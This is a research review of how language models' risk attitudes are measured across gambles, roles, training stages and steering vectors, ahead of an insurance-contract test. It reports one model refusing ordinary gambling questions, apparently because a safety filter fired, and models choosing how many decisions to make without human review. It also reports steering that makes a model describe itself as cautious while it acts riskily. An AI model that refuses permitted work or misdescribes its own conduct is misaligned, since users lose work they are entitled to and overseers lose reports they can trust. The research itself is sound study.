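Some recent models' answers to questions about simple gambles barely change with the wording. These answers are easy to reproduce, but they can have several sources and don't necessarily come from an attitude to risk that would carry over to insurance.

| Source of the answer | How the model chooses | What would change its choice |
|---|---|---|
| A risk attitude | It weighs the average payoff against the spread | A different spread around the same average |
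| The expected-value rule | It computes both averages and takes the higher one | A change in which average is higher |
| A fixed norm | It applies a rule for one kind of situation, such as never letting a bridge fall below its safety threshold | A different kind of situation |

An agent is risk neutral if it follows the expected-value rule in every decision. But a model might follow the rule only when a question looks like an arithmetic exercise, and be cautious when it buys insurance for a family. Mikaelson and colleagues, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, tested how far models' answers carry over from one kind of decision to another.

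### One gamble in dozens of wordings

The researchers tested stability with the choice described earlier between a coin toss for 20 Tokens and each of eleven sure amounts, collecting 50 answers to each question. They varied the answer format, the order of the two options, and whether the eleven sure amounts appeared together or in separate prompts.

They also changed the text. The "structural" variants give the same information in another form. The paper counts 37 of these, though its appendix lists only 31. Some replace "50% chance" with "5 in 10 times" or put the options in a table, while others imitate a legal document, a drill sergeant or a film noir narrator. There are also 31 "semantic" variants, including the original text. The rest add a sentence, such as "It is a Tuesday" or a warning that a financial advisor will review the answer.

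A few of these changes are relevant to the choice. In one variant, the model is told that its goal is to maximise its Tokens, which comes close to asking for the higher average. In another, it is told that Tokens convert to compute credits. A model that answered these differently might only be responding to a new fact. The published figures for both sets of variants cover only the 80% whose results are closest together, so they could also leave out a few large reactions.

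The table gives the results in Tokens. The first row is the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent for one pass through the eleven questions. The other rows give the largest difference in certainty equivalent between versions of the prompt.

| What changes | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same prompt again) | 0.312 | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.002 |
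| Structural variants | 0.860 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Semantic variants | 0.907 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Option order | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Together or separately | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0.185 | 0.022 | 0 |

Larger numbers mean less stability, so Opus 5 is by far the least stable of the four. The paper's text mistakenly calls it the most stable.

For Opus 5, the format of the question affects the measured certainty equivalent more than sampling noise does. With a standard deviation of 0.312 over 50 repetitions, the standard error of the average is only about 0.04. Asking about the sure amounts separately instead of together changes the certainty equivalent by 1.459, and more repetitions would not remove that difference.

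### Why 9.5 counts as neutral

GPT-5.6 has a certainty equivalent of about 9.5 for this toss, slightly below the average payoff of 10. The gap is probably an effect of offering only whole numbers of Tokens rather than a sign of mild risk aversion.

A risk-neutral model prefers the toss to a sure 9, is indifferent between the toss and a sure 10, and prefers a sure 11 to the toss. If it always takes the sure 10, its choices switch between 9 and 10, and the fitted curve puts the certainty equivalent halfway, at 9.5. If it always gambles at 10, the estimate is 10.5, and if it does each half the time, the estimate is 10. Any result from 9.5 to 10.5 is therefore compatible with risk neutrality. The paper calls GPT-4.1 mini risk seeking because its certainty equivalent was 10.02, but a neutral model could easily produce that figure. A slightly risk-averse model with a true certainty equivalent of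 9.2 would also score 9.5, so the test can't distinguish it from a neutral one.

A score of 9.5 also shows that the model takes the sure amount when the averages are equal. A model that followed the expected-value rule but broke ties this way would choose full insurance over every matched contract, and so meet the definition of weak risk aversion. But it would switch to the matched contract if full insurance cost a penny more.

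Most of the leading models switch abruptly, taking the gamble in every run at one sure amount and refusing it in every run at the next. Once a tester has found such a switch, trying sure amounts between the two is better than repeating the same ones, which reveals almost nothing more. Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro switch more gradually in several of the settings that Mikaelson and colleagues tried.

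### Computing the average and acting on it

To see how stability had developed, the researchers gave the toss to fifteen OpenAI models from five generations. Among the full-size models, GPT-4.1 had a certainty equivalent of 7.57, while GPT-5.1 reached 9.29 and GPT-5.6 reached 9.49. Answers generally became more stable over the same generations. The smaller models moved toward risk neutrality less steadily, and GPT-5.4 nano was still clearly risk averse at 7.06, but all sizes of GPT-5.6 were within half a Token of neutrality.

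Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that both trends have the same cause. If newer models compute each option's average payoff and choose the higher one, they will look risk neutral, and their choices won't depend on wording, since a correct calculation gives the same result however the prompt describes the gamble. Older models fit this account too, since they were closer to risk neutral when the prompt listed all the sure amounts together or required them to explain their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier.

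However, the models' written reasoning suggests that most older models could already do the calculation. The researchers compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families, mainly on short scenarios about medicine, investment and similar subjects. In 13,538 answers, a model chose the option with the lower average. Two other models classified the reasons given in these answers, without being told which model had written each one. Eleven of the fourteen models stated an expected value in at least 93% of these answers. Miscalculation explained at most 5% of any model's lower-average choices, except in the GLM family, where it reached 11%.

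In four of the families, the older model more often chose against the numbers because of the scenario. Newer models tended to ignore the scenario. Among answers that followed the expected-value rule, the share that never discussed the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. The main change therefore seems to be that newer models act on the expected value they compute.

OpenAI's models are a partial exception. GPT-4o stated an expected value in only 54% of all its answers, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6. The trend in stability across generations comes entirely from OpenAI models, so the newer models' greater tendency to calculate expected values may explain more of that trend than results from the other model families suggest. This evidence is limited for all the models because, as the paper acknowledges, a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its choice.

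Other studies support the link between reasoning and the expected-value rule. Ge and colleagues compared open models and found that the version of Qwen2.5 7B trained for mathematics was far closer to the rule than the ordinary one. In *Sparks of Rationality*, models that reasoned in response to a neutral prompt valued gains almost linearly, as a risk-neutral agent does. When models did not reason, their choices often hardly changed with the gap between the options' average payoffs. Such a model may turn down many good gambles, but it would also accept many bad ones, so it would be misleading to call it cautious.

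### Larger stakes

The expected-value rule does not describe all of these models' choices. In another test, Mikaelson and colleagues offered six models gambles with an even chance of paying 50% less or 50% more than the average payout, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. The risk premium is the part of that average a model would give up to avoid the gamble.

| Model | Risk premium at $10 | Risk premium at $10 million | Sure amount as good as an even chance of $5 million or $15 million |
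|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 0% | About 8% | $9.2 million |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | About 5% | About 15% | $8.5 million |
| Claude Opus 5 | About 5% | About 15% | $8.5 million |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | About 10% | About 24% | $7.6 million |

The other two, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 8B, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality at every stake. The prompt stated the gamble's expected value, so the other four models' caution can't be due to a failure to compute it.

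The paper treats this as inconsistency across stakes, but a single utility function could make caution rise with the stakes. Someone with $100,000 in savings and logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility, would pay much less than a cent to avoid the $10 gamble and about 13% of the average to avoid the $10 million one. GPT-5.6's choices roughly fit this pattern. The two Claude models' choices are harder to explain this way, because they gave up 5% or 10% to avoid a $10 gamble, and Rabin's theorem makes such caution over small stakes implausible for anyone with savings. The prompts didn't mention savings, so we can't tell what wealth, if any, the models assumed.

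A user who tested one of these four models with small sums would underestimate its caution with a retirement fund. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) had the same problem when designing lottery questions for *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*. With prizes of $10, many models treated the questions as mathematics problems and chose the option with the higher average payout, so models that behaved differently elsewhere got the same score. The researchers needed prizes of $1,000 or more to distinguish them.

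Even without large stakes, a model's choices on one kind of gamble may not predict its choices on another. In Mikaelson and colleagues' tests, GLM-5.2 had a certainty equivalent of 9.5 when it chose for itself between sure Tokens and the toss for 20. When the gamble was an even chance of $400 or nothing, it was willing to accept about $65 instead. A tester would have called the model risk neutral from the first question alone, but extremely risk averse from the second.

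### Choosing for a person

An agent buying insurance usually acts for someone else, so the benchmark repeated the Token gamble with three beneficiaries: the model itself, another AI system, and a human whose preferences the model had to estimate. These are the certainty equivalents for six of the nine models.

| Model | For itself | For another AI | For a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 9.18 | 7.76 |
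| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 9.48 | 7.98 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 9.58 | 8.34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.86 | 9.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

The remaining three models, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3 8B, chose in almost the same way for every beneficiary. Kimi K3 gave up more than a fifth of the average payoff when it chose for a person, although it was close to risk-neutral when it chose for itself. A shopping agent's choices for itself may therefore be a poor predictor of the insurance it would buy for its user.

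Mikaelson and colleagues also count Llama 4 among the models that are more cautious for humans. But all three of its figures are between 9.5 and 10.5, so a risk-neutral model could produce them by breaking ties differently for each beneficiary.

Even the larger shifts may not reflect the models' own caution. The prompt asked the model to estimate what the person would want, and most people are risk averse in experiments like this, so Kimi K3 may have been reasonably predicting that person's preferences.

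The researchers then told the models that the Tokens had consequences. Each Token was worth $10 for a human. For an AI, more Tokens meant more GPU cores in one version, and stronger steering of its future answers towards helpful behaviour in another. Of 42 usable comparisons with the original gamble, 20 showed a reliable change, and 18 of those changes favoured the sure amount. Opus 5's certainty equivalent for itself fell by 0.51 Tokens with GPU cores and 1.06 with steering. GPT-5.6 did not react to any of the consequences.

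### Bridges, banks and pension funds

Models can give stable answers even when they depart from the expected-value rule, so computing averages is not the only source of stability. Mikaelson and colleagues found this in what they call threshold scenarios, where the lower payoff triggers a stated consequence such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank. The models were clearly risk averse in these scenarios, but across three of them, rewording the prompt moved the certainty equivalent by only 1% to 6% of the distance between the gamble's two payoffs.

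Three other scenarios produced similar caution but much less stable answers. In these, the lower payoff was just a smaller quantity, such as less revenue or fewer trips, and rewording moved the certainty equivalent by 15% to 24% of the distance. The researchers tentatively suggest that answers are more stable when the scenario lets a model apply one rule. If a low payoff closes the bridge, the model can follow a rule of never risking it, and then gives the same answer in every wording. If a low payoff only means fewer trips, the model has to choose each time between maximising trips and playing safe, and a small change in the prompt may change its choice.

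Three cases of each kind are not many, but the explanation is plausible and matters for insurance. A model with a rule that homeowners must never be uninsured would give very stable answers about home insurance, but we couldn't use those answers to predict its choices about phone insurance.

The benchmark also includes thirteen short fictional scenarios, or vignettes, each with an even chance of a good or bad result. Six concern human affairs, such as medical treatment and transport, and seven concern an AI system's own resources or powers. Most models were nearly risk neutral in most vignettes, but Opus 5 was strongly risk averse in six of the thirteen. One passage in the paper gives the total number of vignettes as fourteen, but the appendix lists thirteen.

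The researchers separated the effect of the story from that of the numbers by comparing each vignette with a bare gamble of similar size and spread. The story made Opus 5 more cautious in nine vignettes. It had no reliable effect on Sonnet 5, and it affected GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro only in the pension fund vignette. Context affected their predecessors more often. For example, it changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices in 13 of the 21 vignettes and Token settings.

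The pension fund can earn a fixed return every year for ten years, or take an even chance of earning 12% or 2% a year, rates that average 7%. In one run, GPT-5.6 chose a fixed 5.5% and explained that the risk was less appropriate for teachers' retirement savings. Opus 5 often pointed out that pensions are fixed obligations, so a shortfall does more harm than a surplus does good. This is a sensible reason to avoid the gamble, but it may reflect the nature of pension funds more than the model's general attitude to risk.

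Compounding complicates the measurement. Over ten years, money grows 3.11-fold at 12% and 1.22-fold at 2%. The average, 2.16-fold, is equivalent to a fixed return of about 8% a year. A model that maximised average final wealth would therefore turn down a fixed 7.5%, and the benchmark would record it as risk seeking. In 74 of the answers to this vignette whose reasoning the researchers classified, the model calculated final wealth or a similar quantity instead of the 7% average.

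Opus 5 departed furthest from risk neutrality in a vignette about its own autonomy. The model chooses between a fixed number of decisions per hundred that it may make without human review and an even chance of 80 or 10. In one run, Opus 5 accepted a fixed 14, although the gamble averages 45, and explained that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake. If that explanation is accurate, the choice is not evidence of risk aversion, because an agent that doesn't want more autonomy has no reason to prefer the higher average. Gemini 3.8 Flash treated autonomy as something to maximise and took the gamble over a fixed 34.

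Claude Opus 5.5 was harder to classify because it often refused to answer. Refusing to answer is different from choosing the sure amount, although the paper's introduction describes the refusals as more extreme risk aversion. The refusals also depended heavily on presentation. In the autonomy vignette, the model refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. The researchers suspect the wording set off a safety filter.

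### Why another study found every model risk averse

Buchanan and Foster found risk aversion in all twelve models they tested, while most of the nine in this benchmark are close to risk neutral. The choice of models explains part of the difference. Buchanan and Foster's models answered with a single token and no reasoning, and many were older or smaller. GPT-4o, which both studies tested, was risk averse in both. It was also the most risk averse of the older models that Mikaelson and colleagues examined.

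The portfolio setting may have contributed too. The prompts gave a standard deviation for each option, which draws attention to risk, and the question was about investing, the subject that made GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash depart from neutrality in the vignettes. Difficulty with arithmetic is a less likely reason, because the prompts also stated each portfolio's expected return, so a model only had to pick the larger number to follow the expected-value rule.

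The two studies also use different thresholds for risk aversion. Buchanan and Foster call a model risk averse if its estimated β is reliably above zero, however small. For an even chance of earning 12% or 2% over one year, which averages 7%, their lowest estimate of β implies a certainty equivalent of about 6.9%, and their highest about 6.7%. All of their estimates would count as neutral to mildly averse in the vignette study. The studies therefore disagree partly about labels, although the higher estimates imply substantial caution for portfolios with much wider spreads.

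Qwen3 8B's choices depended heavily on the setting. It had the lowest β of the twelve models and was close to risk-neutral with Tokens. But when the benchmark's gambles were in dollars and could pay nothing, it took the sure amount every time, even the smallest one offered.

### What the gambles predict

Mikaelson and colleagues point out that all their gambles have even odds. Insurance usually covers unlikely losses, so a model that gave too much weight only to small probabilities could look risk neutral in this benchmark and then overpay for a low deductible.

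The researchers also did not separate risk attitudes from the declining value of each additional dollar, or test whether their risk profiles predict how a model acts as an agent. Fish and colleagues provide some evidence on the related question of whether lottery choices predict the advice a model gives. They tested 54 models and kept the 29 that were competent and consistent enough to score. Each model answered lottery questions and a survey about activities such as skydiving or disagreeing with an authority figure. It also responded to 508 dilemmas people had written about their own lives, such as whether to pay for training in a new career. Another model judged which responses were riskier.

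The survey scores predicted how risky a model's advice was, but the lottery scores did not. Models recommended the riskier option about 5 percentage points more often for each extra point they scored on the survey's seven-point scale. Opus 5 scored as fairly adventurous in the survey, rating its likelihood of going whitewater rafting at 5 out of 7. Yet it preferred a sure $30,000 to a 1% chance of $10 million, which is worth $100,000 on average.

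Fish and colleagues suggest that the survey score reflects openness to experience and the lottery score reflects caution about money. But they got similar results using only the survey's financial questions, so the subject matter is probably not the whole explanation. Riskier advice also may not indicate a taste for risk. The dilemmas don't state odds, and a model may recommend a career change because it expects the change to work out better on average.

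Models can also look risk averse outside lotteries. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models estimate their chance of succeeding at tasks and decide whether to accept contracts to attempt them. Given those estimates, every model's choices implied risk aversion. This conclusion assumes that the models acted on the estimates they stated. A risk-neutral model that stated an 80% chance of success but acted as if it were 60% would turn down some contracts that are worth accepting at 80%, and so would look risk averse.

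*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for a general attitude. Six models steered a drone through wind, assessed the urgency of medical cases and invested money. In each task, a model chose how to act and rated the danger from 0 to 100 (with the drone, only after the flight). The researchers measured how boldly it acted at a given rating. Five models ranked in the same order, from most to least cautious, in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. With Grok 4 included, the drone ranking was only weakly related to the others, and six models are too few to rule out chance.

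The Rethink Priorities results offer some support for this view. No model in the main panel was reliably risk averse in some of the 21 settings and reliably risk seeking in others, so a model could have a general tendency towards caution even if the strength of that tendency varies greatly between settings.

But the ranking may be consistent because some models habitually rate danger higher than others do. If two models fly the drone in the same way, and one rates the danger at 80 while the other rates it at 50, the first will appear bolder because it flew that way despite rating the danger higher. A model with this habit would look bold in all three tasks, and Sun and colleagues would have found a stable habit in how models use a 100-point scale. Insurance contracts with stated losses and probabilities avoid this problem because the tester doesn't need the model's own rating of the danger.

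## Whether the attitude belongs to the model

If a language model reliably prefers full insurance to the contracts matched to it, the preference could belong to the trained network, meaning the weights that produce every answer, or to the assistant, the helpful character that developers train the network to play by default. It could also belong to another role that the prompt assigns, such as a cautious investor. A model buying for someone else may be predicting what that person would want. A tester can vary these factors one at a time.

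| Whose attitude it might be | Test case | Expected result if so |
|---|---|---|
| The network's | Have the model choose as itself, as a pirate and as a schoolteacher | It prefers insurance in every role |
| The assistant's | Compare the network before and after assistant training, with no role assigned | The preference appears only after the training |
| The assigned role's | Change "cautious investor" to "bold investor" and keep the client the same | The preference changes with the role |
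| The client's | Keep the role and say that the client enjoys gambling | The preference changes with the client |

A model could show more than one of these results. For example, it might be mildly cautious by default but follow a client's wishes when given them.

### Roles and clients

Models readily change their answers when a prompt assigns a role. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025), Wang, Li and Chen gave six small open models a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance. A score of 33 or more counts as high tolerance and 18 or less as low. The models' average scores ranged from 22.7 to 27.8 with neutral prompts, from 14.7 to 25.0 in cautious roles, and from 31.2 to 44.6 in bold ones. However, the cautious prompts mix two of the readings. Most ask the model to play someone such as a retiree, but one asks it to advise a client who can't afford to lose money.

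A model playing a cautious role may not choose as a risk-averse agent would. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested this with auctions in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who knows what the item is worth to her should bid exactly that, whatever her attitude to risk. But when the prompt told models to be risk averse, their average bid fell from 2.67 below the item's value to 4.71 below it. A risk-seeking role led Claude 3.5 Haiku to bid 8.40 above the value. The models seem to have imitated how a cautious or bold person might sound without working out what such a person should do. A model in a cautious role could similarly choose any contract called insurance, even when it is choosing for a farmer who has no crop to lose.

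Some roles also come with instructions about risk. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 gambled as a rich, middle-income or poor person. The poor gambler's sessions were 34 times as long as the rich one's. But the poor gambler's role included an instruction to take calculated risks, and the rich one's an instruction to avoid unnecessary risk, so the difference may have little to do with wealth. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) found that raising the assigned risk attitude from lowest to highest increased models' rate of unsafe moves in a simulated AI development race by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points. It concludes that such a role works as an instruction about how to play and is not evidence of a stable risk preference.

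A fact about the person a model is answering as can change its answers. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) had models answer an investor questionnaire as people of different ages. GPT's average risk score fell from 29.86 for someone in their twenties to 19.87 for someone in their fifties. Age is a reasonable guide to how much investment risk a person can take, so the drop looks more like a prediction about the person than the model's own attitude.

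It is less clear whether models adjust to a client who doesn't mention a risk attitude. Fish and colleagues gave their risk survey to the models and to the 254 people who wrote the study's dilemmas. For each extra point on the writer's survey, models recommended the riskier option 3.2 percentage points more often, with a standard error of 2.4. The corresponding figure for the model's own survey, given earlier, is about 5 points, with a standard error of 2.3. The researchers report no detectable effect of the writer's attitude, but their estimate is compatible with an effect of about 5 points, so the data don't show that the model's attitude matters more.

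### Before and after assistant training

Wang, Li and Chen also compared models at different stages of training. A base model has learned to continue text. Instruction tuning then teaches it to follow instructions, which is a large part of what makes it an assistant. The researchers gave each model thousands of choices between lotteries, fitted about ten kinds of utility function, and measured how often the best one predicted choices it hadn't been fitted to.

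| Model | Risk tolerance, neutral prompt | Increase from cautious to bold role | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 27.8 | 9.8 | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 25.6 | 27.5 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 26.9 | 20.2 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 22.7 | 28.7 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 27.8 | 8.4 | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 24.9 | 9.9 | 60% |

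Instruction tuning made the models' choices more predictable, which is some evidence that a measurable attitude comes with the assistant. It also made the models respond more strongly to roles, so the default attitude became easier to replace. The neutral scores changed little. Wang, Li and Chen call these scores risk neutral, but the scores only fall in or near the questionnaire's average range for people. One question offers a sure $1,000, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 or a 5% chance of $100,000. A risk-neutral agent would take the last option because it has the highest expected payoff, and the questionnaire gives that answer the highest risk score.

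The low figures in the last column are harder to interpret. The paper suggests that these models follow more complicated rules, but a model that often answered at random would be just as hard to predict. The abstract describes the models in the last two rows as aligned with human feedback, while the main text treats them as reasoning models. Their answers were limited to 50 tokens, which left almost no room to reason. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about how either kind of further training affects risk attitudes.

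The researchers then tried to give the models new attitudes. Showing a model up to 40 sample choices generated from a target utility function didn't help it match that function on new questions, but further training did. The targets included risk-averse, risk-seeking and prospect-theory functions. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to give the target answer, the models matched the target on 58% to 97% of new questions. After direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the target answer over the rejected one, they matched it on 85% to 98%. Even a perfect copy would have scored between 94% and just under 100%, because the target choices were partly random.

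A high score doesn't prove that the model learned the exact function, since two risk-averse functions will produce the same choices on many lotteries. But the training clearly changed the models' choices, as did Buchanan and Foster's training to a preset β. On a questionnaire about everyday risks, the trained models' scores differed most on financial questions and much less on health, leisure, ethics and social life. An attitude that a developer can replace through training belongs at most to one version of the network, so a tester would need to repeat the measurement after each update.

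### Changing the model's activations

Researchers can also change a model's choices without altering the prompt or the weights. Each layer of the network passes lists of numbers, called activations, to the next. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to these activations can push the model's answers in a particular direction.

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, built a steering vector from the choices of Gemma 2 9B. The model chose between two gambles with prizes of $0, $50 and $100. The gamble it chose then faced a new random one, and so on for 3,000 choices. Suppose the model chooses gamble g over gamble h with probability

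π(g) / (π(g) + π(h))

where π(g) measures how much it favours g. This is the logit model again. In the long run, each gamble then appears as the current choice in proportion to π. At those frequencies, the model switches from h to g as often as from g to h, because both rates are proportional to π(g)π(h)/(π(g) + π(h)). The list of chosen gambles therefore gives an estimate of π.

Zhu and colleagues next recorded the model's activations as it judged how appealing each gamble was, and used a regression to find which combination of activations best predicted π. Adding this combination made the model more likely to choose the risky option in four test questions, such as an 80% chance of $4,000 against a sure $3,000, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. A vector based on the model's stated certainty equivalents also shifted its choices, but one that contrasted words such as "danger" and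 "safety" had little effect.

The same method also changed how risky the model rated 150 activities, such as bungee jumping. The paper tests the differences between the vectors statistically for these ratings but not for the choices. Dividing its test statistics by the square root of 150 gives the size of the differences. When steering towards risk, the choice-based vector outperformed the word-based vector by 7.3 standard deviations of the difference and the certainty-equivalent vector by 0.2. When steering away from risk, it outperformed them by 0.9 and 1.3 respectively.

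The effect of steering on choices is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers used the same four questions to find the layer where steering worked best. Steering had almost no effect on the choices of the smaller Gemma 2 2B, which took the risky option every time. The vector may also not be specific to risk. When steered towards risk, the larger model described stealing a cable TV connection as a "slightly more minor offense" than some other thefts, which sounds more like leniency than willingness to take risks.

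Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, found that such vectors can have little effect outside the task they were built from. They tested four open models on two tasks that psychologists also give to people. In one, the player turns over cards for points, and in the other, the player inflates a virtual balloon. Both tasks reward the player for continuing, but going too far risks a loss. Vectors built from a model's choices in one task changed its behaviour in that task far more than random vectors did, but their effect in the other task was only 7% as large. This is evidence against a single internal attitude to risk, at least in these models, which have seven or eight billion parameters.

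A study of task preferences suggests how the network and its characters might be related. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B choose between pairs of tasks. They found a direction in its activations that predicted its choices as the default assistant. The same direction partly predicted the choices of an "evil" character whose preferences were slightly opposed to the assistant's. Steering along this direction changed the average rate at which six characters chose a task from about 5% to 95%.

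So the network may use the same machinery to represent the preferences of whichever character it is playing, while the preferences differ between characters. If the same is true of risk, the network has no single risk attitude, and a test that assigns no role measures the assistant's. This is speculative because the tasks weren't gambles, steering didn't work in the same way on the larger Qwen 3.5 122B, and the direction found for that model's assistant didn't carry over to a version fine-tuned to be sadistic.

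### What models say about their own caution

Asking a model how cautious it is would take much less work than testing its choices, and some evidence suggests that this can work. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to make risk-seeking decisions. When asked how they tended to choose between lotteries, the models answered that they were risk-seeking. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that nobody had trained them to describe themselves. It also found that a very small change to a model's weights, or even one steering vector, is enough to produce this kind of self-description, though the effect is specific to the domain.

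The introspection paper argues that these answers require access to the model's own internal workings. A simpler explanation is that the training made words associated with boldness more likely everywhere, including in self-descriptions. Kocielnik and colleagues' results are some evidence against this, because their vectors could make choices bolder with little effect on how the models described themselves. The table shows how often each kind of vector had a clearly larger effect than random vectors, across combinations of method, model, and task or questionnaire.

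| Source of the steering vector | Changed choices | Changed self-descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a particular task | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |
| The model's own choices in the task | 16 of 16 | Weak and inconsistent |
| Descriptions of a personality | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |

Only the task instructions often changed both the models' choices and their self-descriptions. Much of the effect on choices came from cues such as an instruction to flip as many cards as possible, and removing these and similar cues left 32% of that effect. The researchers could also make a model describe itself as cautious while it took more risks, or the reverse, by combining a vector for choices with an opposing one for self-descriptions. This worked in 69% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model. A vendor with access to the weights could in principle make an agent sound more careful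 than it is.

Even without such interference, self-descriptions seem to contain little that is specific to the model. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, had models predict how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure. Across nine evaluations, none of them about risk attitudes, predictions from a general description correlated only 0.04 with actual behaviour. Showing models the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. But a model's predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated 0.28 with its own behaviour, and other models' predictions about themselves correlated 0.35 with it. Leading models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 showed no more knowledge specific to themselves than smaller models did.

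This result is compatible with the finding of Fish and colleagues that a survey predicts how risky a model's advice is. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether a model knows in which situations it will behave a certain way, while Fish and colleagues tested whether models that give bolder survey answers also give bolder advice. A survey could rank models correctly even if none of them could predict its own choices in a particular situation. In five newer models that Fish and colleagues tested later, bolder answers also roughly went with bolder advice.

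The explanations given with the survey answers fit the idea that the attitude belongs to the assistant. Grok 4.20 rated its likelihood of taking a skydiving class at 6 out of 7, citing a personality drawn to exploration. GPT-5.6 Terra answered 3 and added that it had no personal preferences. Neither model can skydive, but they present different characters and give different advice.

### Choices with nothing at stake

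A critic could object that a model's choice of insurance reveals no preference. When the contracts are hypothetical, nobody pays the premium or bears the loss, so no choice is better or worse for the model. On this view, its answer shows only which reply its training made likely. People also answer hypothetical questions, but they have lived with real losses and can use that experience to judge what they would do.

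*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) provides some support. The researchers had seven models choose between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries, and fitted a ranking that correctly predicted 94% of further choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, telling them that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The model had ranked that outcome either high or low. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance.

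The models could have done better work. When they were asked directly for more effort, judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time. The models also responded somewhat to consequences, since their work for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with work for no stated cause. So a coherent set of choices doesn't show that a model will try harder to get what it chose. An insurance test depends on a weaker claim, that a model's choices predict its other choices, and this experiment didn't test that.

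One response to the critic is to give the choice a consequence. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) argue that *Alignment Revisited* used imaginary scenarios and so did not measure revealed preferences. They had 20 models choose tasks and then carry them out. The models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting lists alphabetically, than when it was creative. Like some economists, the researchers define a preference as a disposition to choose.

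A tester could build an insurance problem from such work. Suppose a model has an even chance of having to sort 80 or 160 lists, and can choose one of two free contracts. The first removes 80 lists if the model draws the long task, so it always has 80 left to sort. The second removes 80 lists if the model draws the short task, so it has either none or 160 left. The contracts are matched because each leaves 80 lists on average. The model then has to sort the remaining lists. This would answer the complaint that the choice has no consequences, but not the complaint that nothing matters to the model. The model's attitude to sorting lists might also tell us little about how it would insure a house.

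A test of a model's insurance choices can be useful whether or not the model has anything at stake. A trustee who manages a pension fund may gain nothing from its returns, but her clients still need to know whether she is cautious. Likewise, if a model's disposition predicts which policies it will buy for users, those users have reason to measure that disposition, whatever produces it. Real stakes also don't guarantee a useful measurement. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, 341 people completed a risk task with real incentives before playing the development race, and their scores on the task had almost no correlation with unsafe play (−0.015).

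To support the objection, a critic would need evidence that real consequences change a model's choices. For example, models might prefer insurance when the loss is imaginary, but not when they have to do the sorting or when a purchase spends a real user's money. Describing the stakes in the prompt, as Mikaelson and colleagues did when they linked Tokens to GPU cores or money, would not be enough, because a model might respond to the description alone. If the choices stayed the same when the consequences became real, a critic could still question whether to call them preferences, but the objection would give a user little reason to ignore them.

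Defenders of the test need to show that it predicts delegated purchases. They could measure several models with matched contracts, then have the same models buy policies for clients with known finances, and check whether the first set of choices predicts the second. The results should hold for models and clients not used to design the test. The test should also predict better than a simple baseline, such as the average behaviour of other models, which had a correlation of 0.53 with a model's own behaviour in Blandfort and Pawar's evaluations. If matched contracts predicted an agent's purchases no better than this kind of average, a user would learn little from testing each agent separately.

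## A test with insurance contracts for a language model

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that tests a language model with insurance contracts. Such a study is needed to check whether matched contracts predict an agent's purchases. A tester can derive a design from the theorems and the studies of models' choices among gambles and portfolios, but the design is untried.

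The nearest published work has other aims. *InsurAgent* (2025) uses a language model to simulate how likely people are to buy flood insurance, so it judges the model by how well it matches human behaviour. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) compares a simulated economy in which AI agents bargain over insurance, by default for up to ten rounds, with one that has no insurance market. A purchase depends partly on the price the agents negotiate, so it is ambiguous in the same way as a household's purchase.

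The original theorems were hard to test partly because they cover whole families of contracts at every premium. *Risk-insurance parity* calls measuring preferences on that scale essentially infeasible, and presents its result about a single proportional contract as a much simpler basis for testing.

### Ties and switching prices

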